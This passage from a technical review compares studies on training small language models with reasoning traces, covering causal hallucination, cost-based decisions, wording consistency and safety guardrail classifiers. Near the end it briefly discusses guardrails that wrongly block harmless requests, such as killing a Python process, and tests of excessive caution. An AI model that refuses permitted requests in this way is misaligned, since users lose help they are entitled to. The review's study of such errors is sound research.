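Even so, training on traces without rewriting gave no better mean accuracy than this baseline. (The paper gives the rate for that run as 30.39 in its text and 23.39 in its table, but the mean accuracy is unaffected.) For the other student, Llama3.2-1B, training on unrewritten traces cut the rate from 76.4 to 17.1, but mean accuracy barely changed, going from 55.6 to 55.5 per cent. Accuracy rose about 30 points on non-causal pairs and fell about 30 on causal ones, so the model said "causal" less often but was no better at telling the two kinds apart. A developer might get the same effect from a label-only model by accepting "causal" only when its probability is well above one half, but Zhao and Yan do not include this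 simple baseline.

Mean accuracy was much higher when the student rewrote the traces, at 66.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 63.4 per cent for Llama3.2-1B. There were also far fewer unsupported decisions. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrongly called 37.1 per cent of non-causal pairs causal, down from 88.8 per cent before training.

The trained model would still make many errors, because non-causal pairs are much more common than causal ones. The five test sets contain 3,184 causal pairs and 14,814 non-causal pairs. At the average accuracies above, training would reduce false "causal" answers from about 13,200 to 5,500, but increase missed causal links from about 170 to 980. About 71 per cent of the trained model's "causal" answers would still be wrong, compared with 81 per cent before training. Someone using the model to trace the causes of an accident would have to check every link it proposed.

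### Trace length and fit to the student

Zhao and Yan chose their recipe by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on several kinds of trace, using 16 topics for training and four for testing. Short traces from Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 242 tokens, left the rate at 59.8. Traces from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 317 tokens and gave a rate of 34.7. When Llama-3.1-8B was also given the demonstrations to follow, its traces averaged 482 tokens and the rate fell to 30.6. Rewriting these longest traces lowered the rate to 24.4. Zhao and Yan conclude that small models benefit from long traces on this task because they explain more of the passage and include more steps.

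The pattern is clear, but trace length may not be its cause, because the traces also differ in author and style. Longer traces also meant more updates, for the same reason that bare labels meant fewer. Zhao and Yan give only the hallucination rate for these runs, so longer traces may have shifted the bias without improving the judgements, as unrewritten traces did for Llama3.2-1B.

Other studies disagree about whether students learn better from short or long reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which small students learned better from short solutions, and even a little long data made them much worse. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) found the opposite with students of 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, tested mainly on mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Other models shortened the teacher's traces to between 9 and 21 per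 cent of their original length. The full traces gave higher accuracy in all 14 comparisons, although for the smallest student the gap was only 2 to 6 points. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as long, since reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and 482 is short by their standards.

Griot and colleagues also separated the effect of a trace's length from that of its content. They cut off the original traces so that they had the same number of training tokens as the shortened versions. For the smallest student, the shortened traces usually worked better than the cut-off ones. Content therefore matters even when length is fixed, which supports Zhao and Yan's view that the explanation in a trace matters.

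Zhao and Yan's evidence on perplexity is weaker. Earlier work on mathematics recommended choosing the trace with the lowest perplexity. They tried this and got a hallucination rate of 39.3, worse than the 34.1 they got by using all the Llama-3.1-8B traces. They still require that rewriting not raise perplexity, because it lowered the hallucination rate only when perplexity fell. But rewriting the 317-token traces raised perplexity only from 2.35 to 2.36 while the hallucination rate rose from 34.7 to 42.8, and a different rewriting prompt gave 2.34 and 33.8. A perplexity gap of 0.02 is unlikely to account for a 9-point difference in the hallucination rate. The two prompts may have changed the content or length of the traces in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

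Other work gives some support to the broader idea that traces should suit the student. According to *TraceForge* (2026), synthetic traces from an earlier method, Trace Inversion, were sometimes better for training students than the original traces, but they gave weaker results on code, where their style and format did not match.

The final rate of 6.26 also depends on how the data is split. With the same recipe, the same student had a rate of 24.4 in the test on four topics. Because the rate can be positive or negative, opposite biases in different test groups cancel out in the average. A model biased 20 points towards "causal" on one group of topics and 20 points away from it on another would average zero.

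### New texts and false hints

Zhao and Yan tested models trained on one EventStoryLine split on two other datasets, Causal-TimeBank, which uses news, and MAVEN-ERE, which uses Wikipedia. They also tried pairs of events in different sentences of EventStoryLine, after training only on pairs within one sentence. Each cell gives the result before and after training:

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B: CHR | Mean accuracy | Llama3.2-1B: CHR | Mean accuracy |
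|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank | 84.6 → 11.4 | 51.5 → 66.8 | 67.8 → 4.3 | 45.9 → 61.5 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 84.7 → 11.1 | 52.5 → 64.9 | 73.8 → 7.8 | 50.8 → 62.9 |
| Pairs across sentences | 54.5 → 1.4 | 59.8 → 69.9 | 93.9 → 4.5 | 51.6 → 59.5 |

Mean accuracy rose by 8 to 16 points in all six cases, so the models learned more than the quirks of one dataset. The test across sentences is less independent than the other two because it uses all the available causal pairs, most of which presumably come from news topics the models had already seen in training.

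In another test, Zhao and Yan added a false hint to each question, telling the model that a causal pair had no causal relationship or that a non-causal pair had one. Mean accuracy fell by only about 3 points, to 63.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60.3 per cent for Llama3.2-1B, and most of the loss was on causal pairs. Zhao and Yan interpret this as a sign of robust causal judgement, but they didn't give the hints to the untrained students, so the test cannot show that training made them more robust. They didn't try true hints either, and a model that had learned to ignore everything except the passage would also pass.

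The closest thing to an untrained control is a test of other models. In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave similar false hints to GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-14B. Both models' accuracy dropped sharply, and Qwen2.5-14B got as few as 1 per cent of causal pairs right.

That study also includes a case where training on traces seems to have made hallucination worse. Unlike its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-14B leans towards "non-causal" and often replies that the text gives too little information. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On texts of under 300 words, the original appears, from the reported figures, to have wrongly called about 11 per cent of non-causal pairs causal, and the distilled version about 60 per cent. Overall accuracy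 fell from 64.3 to 58.2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 leans towards "causal", and the researchers suggest that the student picked up this bias from its teacher. The traces were not written for this task, and there was no student trained only on labels for comparison. Still, the result suggests that using a biased teacher without a filter like Zhao and Yan's can increase hallucination.

### Drawing a causal graph first

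Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, present CDCR-SFT, a method that trains a model to write out a causal graph in its reasoning trace, reason over the graph, and then answer. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops.

The training questions come from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no puzzles about small imaginary worlds. In one, a husband's decision to set an alarm affects both whether his wife sets it and whether it rings. The wife's decision also affects whether it rings. The question is whether the husband has a positive effect on the alarm apart from his influence on his wife. The trace lists the three variables and their arrows, then compares the chance of ringing with and without the husband's action while keeping the wife's behaviour as it would be without him. She sets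 the alarm 74 per cent of the time in that case, so the direct effect is

$$0.26 \times (0.41 - 0.08) + 0.74 \times (0.86 - 0.54) \approx 0.32$$

This is positive, so the answer is yes.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces. The extended version of the paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (2025), shows that the prompt gave it CLadder's formal graph and calculations, so its task was closer to translating a solution than finding one. It had up to 15 attempts to reach the right answer. Li and colleagues obtained 6,357 traces and expanded them to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows. They added 10,000 general instructions and trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. As a control, they trained the same models on the same questions with answers only.

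The hallucination benchmark is HaluEval, which contains pairs of texts, one factual and one with false or unverifiable content. The model judges whether a text is hallucinated, so the score measures how well it spots hallucinations rather than how often it produces them. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Model | CLadder: answers only | CLadder: graph traces | HaluEval: best prompt | HaluEval: answers only | HaluEval: graph traces |
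|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 95.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.9 | 92.4 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 69.6 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 51.7 |

On CLadder, training on graph traces beat training on answers alone for every model, by 3 to 25 points. This fits Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic results, since most CLadder puzzles need several steps of calculation. The test set may slightly favor the method, because DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the training traces, flagged test questions as having wrong reasoning or answers, and human reviewers then removed 189 of about 2,100.

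The evidence on hallucination is much weaker. Li and colleagues report a reduction of up to 11 per cent, but this compares the trained Llama-3.1-8B's score of 54.9 with 43.4 for the weakest of five prompting methods. The gain over the best prompt is 3.2 points. With 1,500 test items, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so two of the four trained models did no better than chance. Training on graph traces beat training on answers alone for all four models, by 3 to 10 points, but partly because answer-only training pushed three of them below their best prompted score. On WIQA, a test about the effects of changes in everyday processes, Llama-3.1-8B's gain over the best prompt is similar, at 3.3 points, or seven questions out of 212.

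It isn't clear that the graph itself produces the gains. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' graphs out of 10 before and after training. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average grade rose only from 8.97 to 9.17, while accuracy on CLadder was 18 points higher than the model's best prompted result. CLadder's questions state which variables affect which, so drawing the graph is mostly copying, and the harder part is choosing and carrying out the right calculation. Li and colleagues did not train a model on ordinary step-by-step traces for the same questions, which would have shown how much the graph adds. The graph can also be wrong without visibly affecting the decision. In a frog-population example that the extended version presents as a success, the entry for tadpole survival lists egg-laying as a cause, but the entry for egg-laying doesn't list survival as an effect.

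## Acting on a stated probability

Whether a decision is supported can depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the facts. A 30 per cent chance that a student will drop out may justify offering tutoring, but not giving the student's place to someone else. If a model states a probability and then acts against it, someone can see the error without knowing what will happen to the student. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to act on the probabilities they state, with and without written reasoning.

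### The cost threshold

Suppose that a model must choose between acting and holding back, and that acting is right if a certain event is going to happen. Acting when the event doesn't happen is a false alarm, with cost $c_{\text{FP}}$. Holding back when it does happen is a miss, with cost $c_{\text{FN}}$. If the model gives the event a probability of $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$ and holding back has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$. Acting is at least as good when

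$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}} \le p\,c_{\text{FN}}$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p \ge p^\star = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

One test item describes a 27-year-old student who passed none of nine courses over two semesters. The model must choose whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support has the lower expected cost when the probability of dropout is above $100/1{,}100$, or about 0.091. If the model reports a dropout probability of 0.30, support has an expected cost of $0.70 \times 100 = 70$ and holding back has an expected cost of $0.30 \times 1{,}000 = 300$. Holding back would therefore be inconsistent with the reported probability, even if that probability were wrong.

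The prompts never state the threshold. They present each case in eight framings, which come in pairs with the same payoff structure. With a threshold of 0.091, the framings look like this:

| Payoff structure | Framings | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 for certain, or lose 1,100 if the event happens |
| Hedge | Betting, trading | Risk 100 to gain 1,000 if the event happens, or decline |
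| Sure or uncertain payment | Contingency fee, holding out for a better price | Take 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Abstract ratio | Relative costs, relative rewards | One mistake costs ten times as much as the other, or one right decision earns ten times as much |

In the protective framings, a miss costs 1,000 rather than 1,100, because a model that does not act saves the 100 it would have paid.

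The cases come from 20 public datasets, ten from each, on subjects such as loans, hospital readmission, spam and machine failure. Yamin and colleagues combined every case with five pairs of costs, which give thresholds of 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 and 0.909. Eight framings and two repetitions bring the total to 16,000 prompts for each prompting style. They tested three Gemma 4 models, with 5.1, 8 and 12 billion parameters, and three Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion.

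### Contradictions and shifting beliefs

A model can make its decision consistent with its stated probability by changing the probability. For example, it might put a student's risk of dropout at 0.30 when it sees only the student's record, but at 0.05 when it also sees the costs. Not acting is consistent with the second estimate, but the estimate should not have changed, because the costs carry no information about the student.

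Yamin and colleagues therefore use two measures. They first ask the model for the probability in five separate conversations that don't mention a decision, and average the answers to get $p_E$. They then ask for a decision, and the model reports a new probability, $p'$, along with its action. The belief-conditional decision error is the share of actions that contradict $p'$. The belief distortion error is the average distance between $p'$ and $p_E$.

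Some of that distance is sampling noise, since a model rarely gives the same number every time. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma_C$ in the decision prompt and $\sigma_A$ in the earlier one, the distance expected from noise alone is about

$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is 0.087. Yamin and colleagues remove it by subtracting squares, so a measured distance of 0.20 leaves an excess of $\sqrt{0.20^2 - 0.087^2}$, or 0.18. The correction is approximate, and they treat the floor only as a reference point.

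### Training a model on its own beliefs

For each case, the target probability is the average of the model's own earlier estimates, and the target action is the one that average implies given the costs. Suppose the model's five estimates for the student were 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35. The target would be "0.30, offer support" with the costs above, and "0.30, hold back" with the costs reversed. The targets don't use the true outcomes, so they would be the same whether or not the student dropped out.

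In the short format, the target contains only the probability and the action. For the reasoning format, Yamin and colleagues take the earlier trace whose probability was closest to the average, change its final number to the average, and add a templated calculation that uses the costs in the prompt. The model thus learns from its own discussion of the evidence followed by arithmetic that is always correct, without any text from a stronger teacher.

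To test whether the skill transfers, they kept five domains out of training: wildfires, gamma-ray signals, room occupancy, online purchases and heart disease. For each model and format, they also trained eight versions that each left out two framings. Four versions left out both framings of one payoff structure, such as betting and trading. The other four left out one framing from each of two structures, so the other framing of each structure stayed in training.

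### What the models learned

When the untrained models answered in the short format, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, and larger models did little better. A model could do about as well by ignoring the thresholds and acting whenever its probability was above one half. For any probability between 0.167 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.833, it would be wrong at two of the five thresholds, an error rate of 40 per cent. It would make fewer errors at more extreme probabilities.

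Short-format training reduced contradictions for every model in every test, and reasoning-format training reduced them further in almost every comparison. On familiar framings, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves less than 2 per cent of the time.

Those three models were fairly coherent when Yamin and colleagues asked them to reason first without training them, with error rates of 5 to 8 per cent. Most of their improvement over short answers came from writing out the reasoning. Training mattered more for the three smaller models, which still made errors on 15 to 50 per cent of items when prompted to reason. Training cut those errors several-fold, consistent with the earlier results on arithmetic.

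New payoff structures were much harder. When training had left out a whole structure, short-format models gave self-contradictory answers on 16 to 43 per cent of its items. Reasoning-format training usually still did better, but it transferred less well to new structures than to anything else. On new structures, the 8-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models did worse after this training than their untrained versions did when prompted to reason.

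One possible cause is that a likely event is a reason to pay the certain amount in the insurance framing but a reason to turn it down in the contingency-fee framing. A model that had learned to associate likely events with the certain option would choose wrongly in the second framing. The pooled results don't show whether this happened.

After short-format training, the models applied the costs about as well in new domains as in familiar ones. Five of the six had error rates within 3 points of their rates on familiar domains, and the sixth did better on the new ones. The models were less able to keep the probability steady in new domains. Short-format training reduced the excess distortion from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12, and new framings added at most 0.02, but new domains doubled or tripled the excess distortion.

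Memorization could explain some of the steadiness on familiar domains. Yamin and colleagues split the data by item, and elsewhere in the paper an item is one case with one pair of costs in one framing. If the split used the same definition, a student in the test set could also have appeared in training with different costs, and the model could have recalled the probability it learned for that student. The new domains are the better test because they don't have this problem.

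Once the model has read the payoffs correctly, a line of code could compare its probability with the threshold without arithmetic errors. The paper doesn't include this baseline, which would have shown how much of the remaining error comes from misreading the payoffs and how much from the calculation.

### When a cost is missing

The paper's second task comes closer to hallucinated decisions in the narrow sense. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the items with irrelevant sentences of similar length. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." On these items, the model should report its probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

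The threshold formula shows why. With a probability of 0.30 and a miss cost of 1,000, support is worthwhile only if $0.70\,c_{\text{FP}} \le 300$, which means a false alarm can cost at most about 429. The prompt doesn't include enough information to tell whether it does. A human adviser might reasonably guess that a 45-minute meeting is a much smaller loss than a student dropping out, but the test counts this guess as an error.

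The figures below are percentages and show the range across the six models:

| | Untrained, short answers | Short-format training | Reasoning-format training | Routed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly identifies what is missing, if anything | 11–43 | 85–99.7 | 59–93 | 85–99.7 |
| Contradicts its own probability on complete cases | – | 12–27 | 9–50 | 2–18 |
| Gets the whole item right | At most 30 | 78–94 | Lower than short-format for every model | 88–99 for five models |

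Half of the items had both costs, so a model that always answered that it had enough information would have scored 50 per cent on the first row. The untrained models scored lower, so deciding without enough information can't have been their only error. They must also have given wrong labels, or none, for many of the items that had both costs.

Models trained in the short format were better at recognising missing information than those trained in the reasoning format, but the way Yamin and colleagues built the items may have made this easy to learn. In all eight framings, the sentence about false alarms begins "If the event does not occur" and the sentence about misses begins "If the event occurs". A model could find the right label by checking for these openings, even in a framing it had never seen. Real requests omit information in less regular ways, and questions with no answer are a different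 test of abstention.

Training one model both to flag missing costs and to decide led to worse decisions on complete cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models. A short-format model first checks whether both costs are given. If it finds that one is missing, it gives its probability, names the missing cost and stops. If it finds both, a reasoning-format model trained only on complete cases makes the decision. An error by either model counts as an error for the combined system.

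The pair got 88 to 99 per cent of items completely right for five of the six models. For the smallest Gemma, the pair came within two points of short-format training alone. The gate is the same model as in short-format training, so the whole gain comes from handing the decision to a specialist. But in the experiment the specialist receives a different version of the prompt, which the benchmark supplies for every case. A company using this design would have to rewrite each case or train the specialist on the wording the gate receives.

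### Coherence is not accuracy

None of these results shows that the models estimate risk well. If a student's true chance of dropping out is 0.05 and the model reports 0.30, it will offer support and score as coherent, even though the expected cost of offering support is $0.95 \times 100 = 95$ and that of withholding it is $0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 50$. A model that gave every student a probability of 0.50 and applied the threshold correctly would score perfectly on both of the paper's measures. Training preserves the model's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

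A contradiction can also mean that the stated probability is wrong and the action is right. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), an earlier paper by Yamin and others, offers a way to check. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about an outcome, then the model's action should not help to predict that outcome once the probability is known:

$$\text{action} \perp \text{outcome} \mid \text{stated probability}$$

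The test compares a predictor that uses only the stated probability with one that also uses the action. If adding the action improves the predictions, the action carries information that the stated probability lacks. Training the model to follow its stated probability could then discard useful information. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* doesn't report this test for its fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether their decisions became better or only more consistent with their stated probabilities.

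Stronger models may need such training less. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models without it 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then estimated the probability at which each model switched from holding back to acting. This switching point was close to the instructed threshold for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plot, and further from it for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B. Weaker models often switched at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

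### Agreement across repeated samples

A model's decision can match its stated probability in every response and still change when the model is asked again. With a threshold of 0.091 for acting, the model may reach a probability of 0.06 in one response and hold back, then reach 0.15 in another and act.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of this variation comes from the trace. They had two untrained models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write five traces for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each trace. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between traces. Averaging over several traces, as Yamin and colleagues do for their targets, removes part of this variation. They don't report how often the trained models changed their decision on a second attempt.

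*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks which of four actions an agent prefers as it reasons. Before any reasoning, the action the agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, only slightly above the 0.25 expected by chance. The agent typically settled on its action about halfway through the trace. The preferred action changed between consecutive checks 13.3 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 1.9 per cent in the last tenth. The reasoning therefore seems to shape the choice, but much of the text comes after the agent has made it.

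Training on traces can also make the final decision agree more often with the written reasons. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, this agreement was about 9 points higher than in the untrained model and 7 points higher than in a model rewarded only for correct answers. The teacher had seen the right label before writing each trace, so its reasons almost always matched the label that followed.

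### Agreement across wordings

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reword a multiple-choice question and check that the answer stays the same. The test questions come in three wordings, and the score depends on how much a model's accuracy varies between them. Consistency improved in five of six comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, the average standard deviation across wordings fell from about 0.22 to 0.16.

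Several things other than trace fine-tuning could explain this. The trained models received a prompt that told them to paraphrase the question, while the untrained ones received an ordinary prompt, so the instruction alone may have helped. Choi also selected questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had been inconsistent, which made its starting score unusually low. The study had no label-only control, and on the general knowledge questions the models paraphrased the question, answered it, and only then gave their reasoning. On mathematics, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.8 to 68.5 per cent even though it became more consistent.

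Label-only training can make a model less sensitive to wording too. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Jaekeol Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one-word labels and a single fixed instruction. He measured how much their ranking scores varied over ten new wordings of the instruction. Training reduced the variation by 67 to 71 per cent in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 54 to 57 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores already varied little, and training produced no reliable change.

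The scoring method can also change the result. On a second task, about product searches, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive to wording after training when it generated its label freely. This increase largely disappeared when Jaekeol Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, although average accuracy was nearly the same.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of traces and labels. The models read several documents, which may disagree, and either answer a question or refuse because the evidence is insufficient. In the trace, the model judges each document and then describes how the documents conflict. Across three prompts of 1,965, 195 and 40 words, no trace-trained model's score varied by more than 0.034 on any measure, while the untrained models' F1 scores for refusing varied by 0.24 to 0.40.

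All three prompts had appeared in training, however, and models trained on answers alone were also fairly stable across the two prompts they were trained on. Llama-3.1-8B had F1 scores of 79.6 and 79.3 on those prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B had 74.3 and 76.9. The traces mainly improved the decisions themselves, raising F1 by about 14 points for both models on the 40-word prompt. That gain may not come from the reasoning itself, because the traces included a judgement on every document, and the answer-only models were not trained on those judgements.

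A model's overall accuracy can also stay the same while its individual decisions change. It could get 80 of 100 cases right with one wording and a different 80 right with another, which would mean that as many as 40 decisions changed. *RoParQ* avoids this problem by measuring variation for each question separately, while the other two studies compare scores for the whole test.

### Using consistency to choose traces

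An older approach uses consistency to pick the training traces. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) introduced CREST, which trains a model on its own reasoning. The model writes 16 traces for each multiple-choice question. Like *STaR*, CREST discards traces that lead to the wrong answer. It then prompts the model with each remaining trace to judge, one option at a time, whether that option is correct. A good trace should support the right option and rule out the others, so CREST drops traces that lead to too many wrong answers on these follow-up questions. Finally, it trains the model to prefer traces that lead to more right ones.

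The extra filter raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points over keeping every trace with a correct answer, across two models and three datasets. The final stage usually added more. But label-only training beat the full method in four of the six comparisons. Its biggest lead was on ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate entrance exams, where Gemma 7B scored 81.9 per cent with labels and 70.0 per cent with CREST, and Llama 3 8B scored 77.4 and 69.5 per cent. The corrected formula from Zhu and colleagues predicts that traces would raise Llama's score by about 5 points, so ReClor is another hard task where difficulty alone doesn't predict the benefit. The models generated their own traces, and the reasoning in them may have been too weak for training on logic.

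*EpiCaR* (2026), which uses *STaR* as its main baseline, warns that training a model on its own traces that reach the right answer often harms calibration. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) applies the consistency check when the model is in use rather than during training. It generates alternative traces by changing critical tokens, then favours answers that stay the same when the question is paraphrased, with weights that depend on how much the wording differs. This can filter out an answer that depends on one phrasing, but not a misconception that persists across every paraphrase.

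## Safety classifiers and synthetic borderline cases

Developers can also use a model's inconsistent answers to choose training examples. If a model labels a message "harmful" in one sample and "harmless" in the next, the message is probably close to the boundary between the two labels. Such borderline cases are important for guardrails, the safety classifiers that screen a chatbot's incoming requests and its replies, because a guardrail has to learn where that boundary is to catch real threats without blocking harmless requests. A guardrail that blocks "How do I kill a Python process?" as a threat of violence has made a hallucinated decision, because nothing in the request supports it.

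### Why borderline cases are informative but unreliable

Suppose a developer orders requests about a medicine by how much an answer could help someone cause harm, from how to store it to how to poison someone with it. The policy's cutoff lies somewhere in between. Labeling requests at the two ends gives the developer almost no information about where. Labeling a request in the middle rules out half of the possible positions, and labeling one in the middle of the remaining range halves it again. Ten labels chosen this way can narrow 1,024 possible positions to one.

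The training loss also gives more weight to borderline cases, because its gradient on the correct label's logit shrinks as the label's probability rises. The gradient's size is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.50 at a probability of 0.50, so one borderline example has as much influence as fifty easy ones.

However, borderline cases are easy to mislabel, because misreading one small detail can lead an annotator to the wrong label. One wrong label at the midpoint sends the search for the boundary into the wrong half. A large loss also doesn't prove that an example is useful. An easy example with the wrong label gives a gradient of 0.99 in the wrong direction, so a developer who collects every example a model gets wrong will also collect labelling mistakes.

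Labeling mistakes can make up a large share of a good model's apparent errors. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026), two reviewers checked 200 test documents. The classifier disagreed with the original label on 25 of them, and the reviewers concluded that the label was wrong in 15 of those cases.

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to recheck a sample of their guardrail's apparent errors on public tests. With the corrected labels, its F1 score for detecting harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9 per cent. The check was biased towards their model, because the annotators saw its explanations and reviewed only cases it had supposedly got wrong. But the corrections also raised the score of Llama Guard 3, an unrelated guardrail from Meta, by 0.9 points, so some of the original labels were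 probably wrong.

### Finding, writing and editing borderline cases

A developer who already has labelled data can find borderline cases by running a trained model on each item several times and keeping the items on which its answers vary. These are real examples, but they keep their existing labels, including any wrong ones. A developer without labelled data can ask a model to write a new case that falls just on one side of the boundary between labels. The intended label is right only if the case does fall on that side.

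Another method is to edit an example just enough to change the correct label. In the bank's data, "The hotel charged my card twice for the same night" is a dispute, but "A hotel I have never visited charged my card twice" looks like fraud. Since most of the wording stays the same, a model can't tell the two examples in such a minimal pair apart by topic or style.

Researchers in language processing were already using minimal pairs around 2020, calling them counterfactually augmented data when used for training and contrast sets when used for testing. XSTest, a test of excessive caution in chatbots, uses a similar idea. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026).

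### Guardrails trained with and without traces

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled requests and replies, with and without reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces after being given the correct labels and told not to mention them, so the traces are justifications after the fact. The researchers filtered out traces that were repetitive or rambling or that revealed the label.

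They tested the models on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, which the model reads together with each request. The scores are F1 for the "harmful" label:

| Training | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Both modes, answering directly | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Both modes, reasoning first | 0.846 | 0.868 |
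| Full traces, then a second round with hard cases | 0.848 | 0.875 |

Full traces raised the average safety score by only 0.009, and scores fell on five of the nine tests. Most of the gain came from two tests, OpenAI's moderation set (0.724 to 0.793) and replies to XSTest prompts (0.879 to 0.938). The second gain is encouraging because XSTest targets cases where harmless and harmful requests look alike.

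The overall gain could still be due to chance. Repeated answers from one model gave standard deviations of up to about 0.005, but these don't include variation from retraining. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained four models on different random sets of 5,000 examples, the scores also had a standard deviation of 0.005. If the models in the table vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about $0.005 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.007$. Traces also raised the safety score of a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 0.807 to 0.830, which makes a real benefit more likely.

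On custom policies, nearly all of Llama's gain came from CoSA, a test whose policies can contradict what the model learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game. Traces raised Llama's CoSA score from 0.818 to 0.882, but raised its score on the other test, DynaGuardrail, only from 0.871 to 0.876. Reasoning plausibly helps when a model has to apply an unfamiliar rule instead of its usual idea of harm. However, Gemma's average on custom policies barely moved, from 0.831 to 0.834, so this advantage may depend on the model.

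One-sentence traces of about 15 tokens did as well as full traces of about 300 on the safety benchmarks, but lost most of the gain on custom policies. They made each decision take 35 per cent longer than in the label-only model, compared with 171 per cent longer for full traces.

Sreedhar and colleagues also conclude that training on traces needs less data, because 5,000 examples gave the same safety score as the whole dataset. But they didn't train the label-only model on a smaller set, and it might have done just as well with 5,000 examples. The number of training passes matters too. A model trained on 500 traces averaged 0.746 with the usual five passes and 0.828 with fifty.

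### Learning from traces without writing them

Sreedhar and colleagues trained the dual-mode model on examples of which half had a reasoning trace and half had only a label, with a marker at the start of each prompt indicating whether to write a trace. When this model answered directly, it scored 0.847 on the safety benchmarks, against 0.832 for the label-only model. Training on traces therefore seems to have helped even when the model wrote none before deciding, as Hsieh and colleagues found with their two separate training tasks. On custom policies, the model still did better when it wrote a trace.

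To build a guardrail called CoLaGuard, Sai and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out the *GuardReasoner* traces, then replaced the written steps with "latent" ones in stages. In a latent step, the model passes its internal state back to itself as the next input instead of producing a word. By the end of training, it took six latent steps before giving its labels. It matched GuardReasoner's average F1 (83.78 against 83.77 per cent) and took 0.34 seconds per query instead of 4.4.

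When Sai and colleagues removed the latent steps at test time, F1 fell to 80.92. This suggests that the steps help the model classify, but some of the drop could have come from removing steps it was trained to use. The researchers also did not train a comparison model on the same examples with labels alone. The experiment therefore shows that a guardrail can decide without written reasoning, but not how much training on the reasoning traces helped.

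### Training on mined hard cases

To find hard cases, Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guardrail judge each training item four times. It judged 85 per cent of the items correctly all four times. They added extra copies of the items it got right two or three times to the original data and trained the model for a second round.

Leaving out items with no right answers, or only one, is meant to separate hard cases from labelling errors. Let $q$ be the chance that one answer agrees with the item's label. If the four answers are independent, the chance of keeping the item is

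$$P(\text{keep}) = 6q^2(1-q)^2 + 4q^3(1-q)$$

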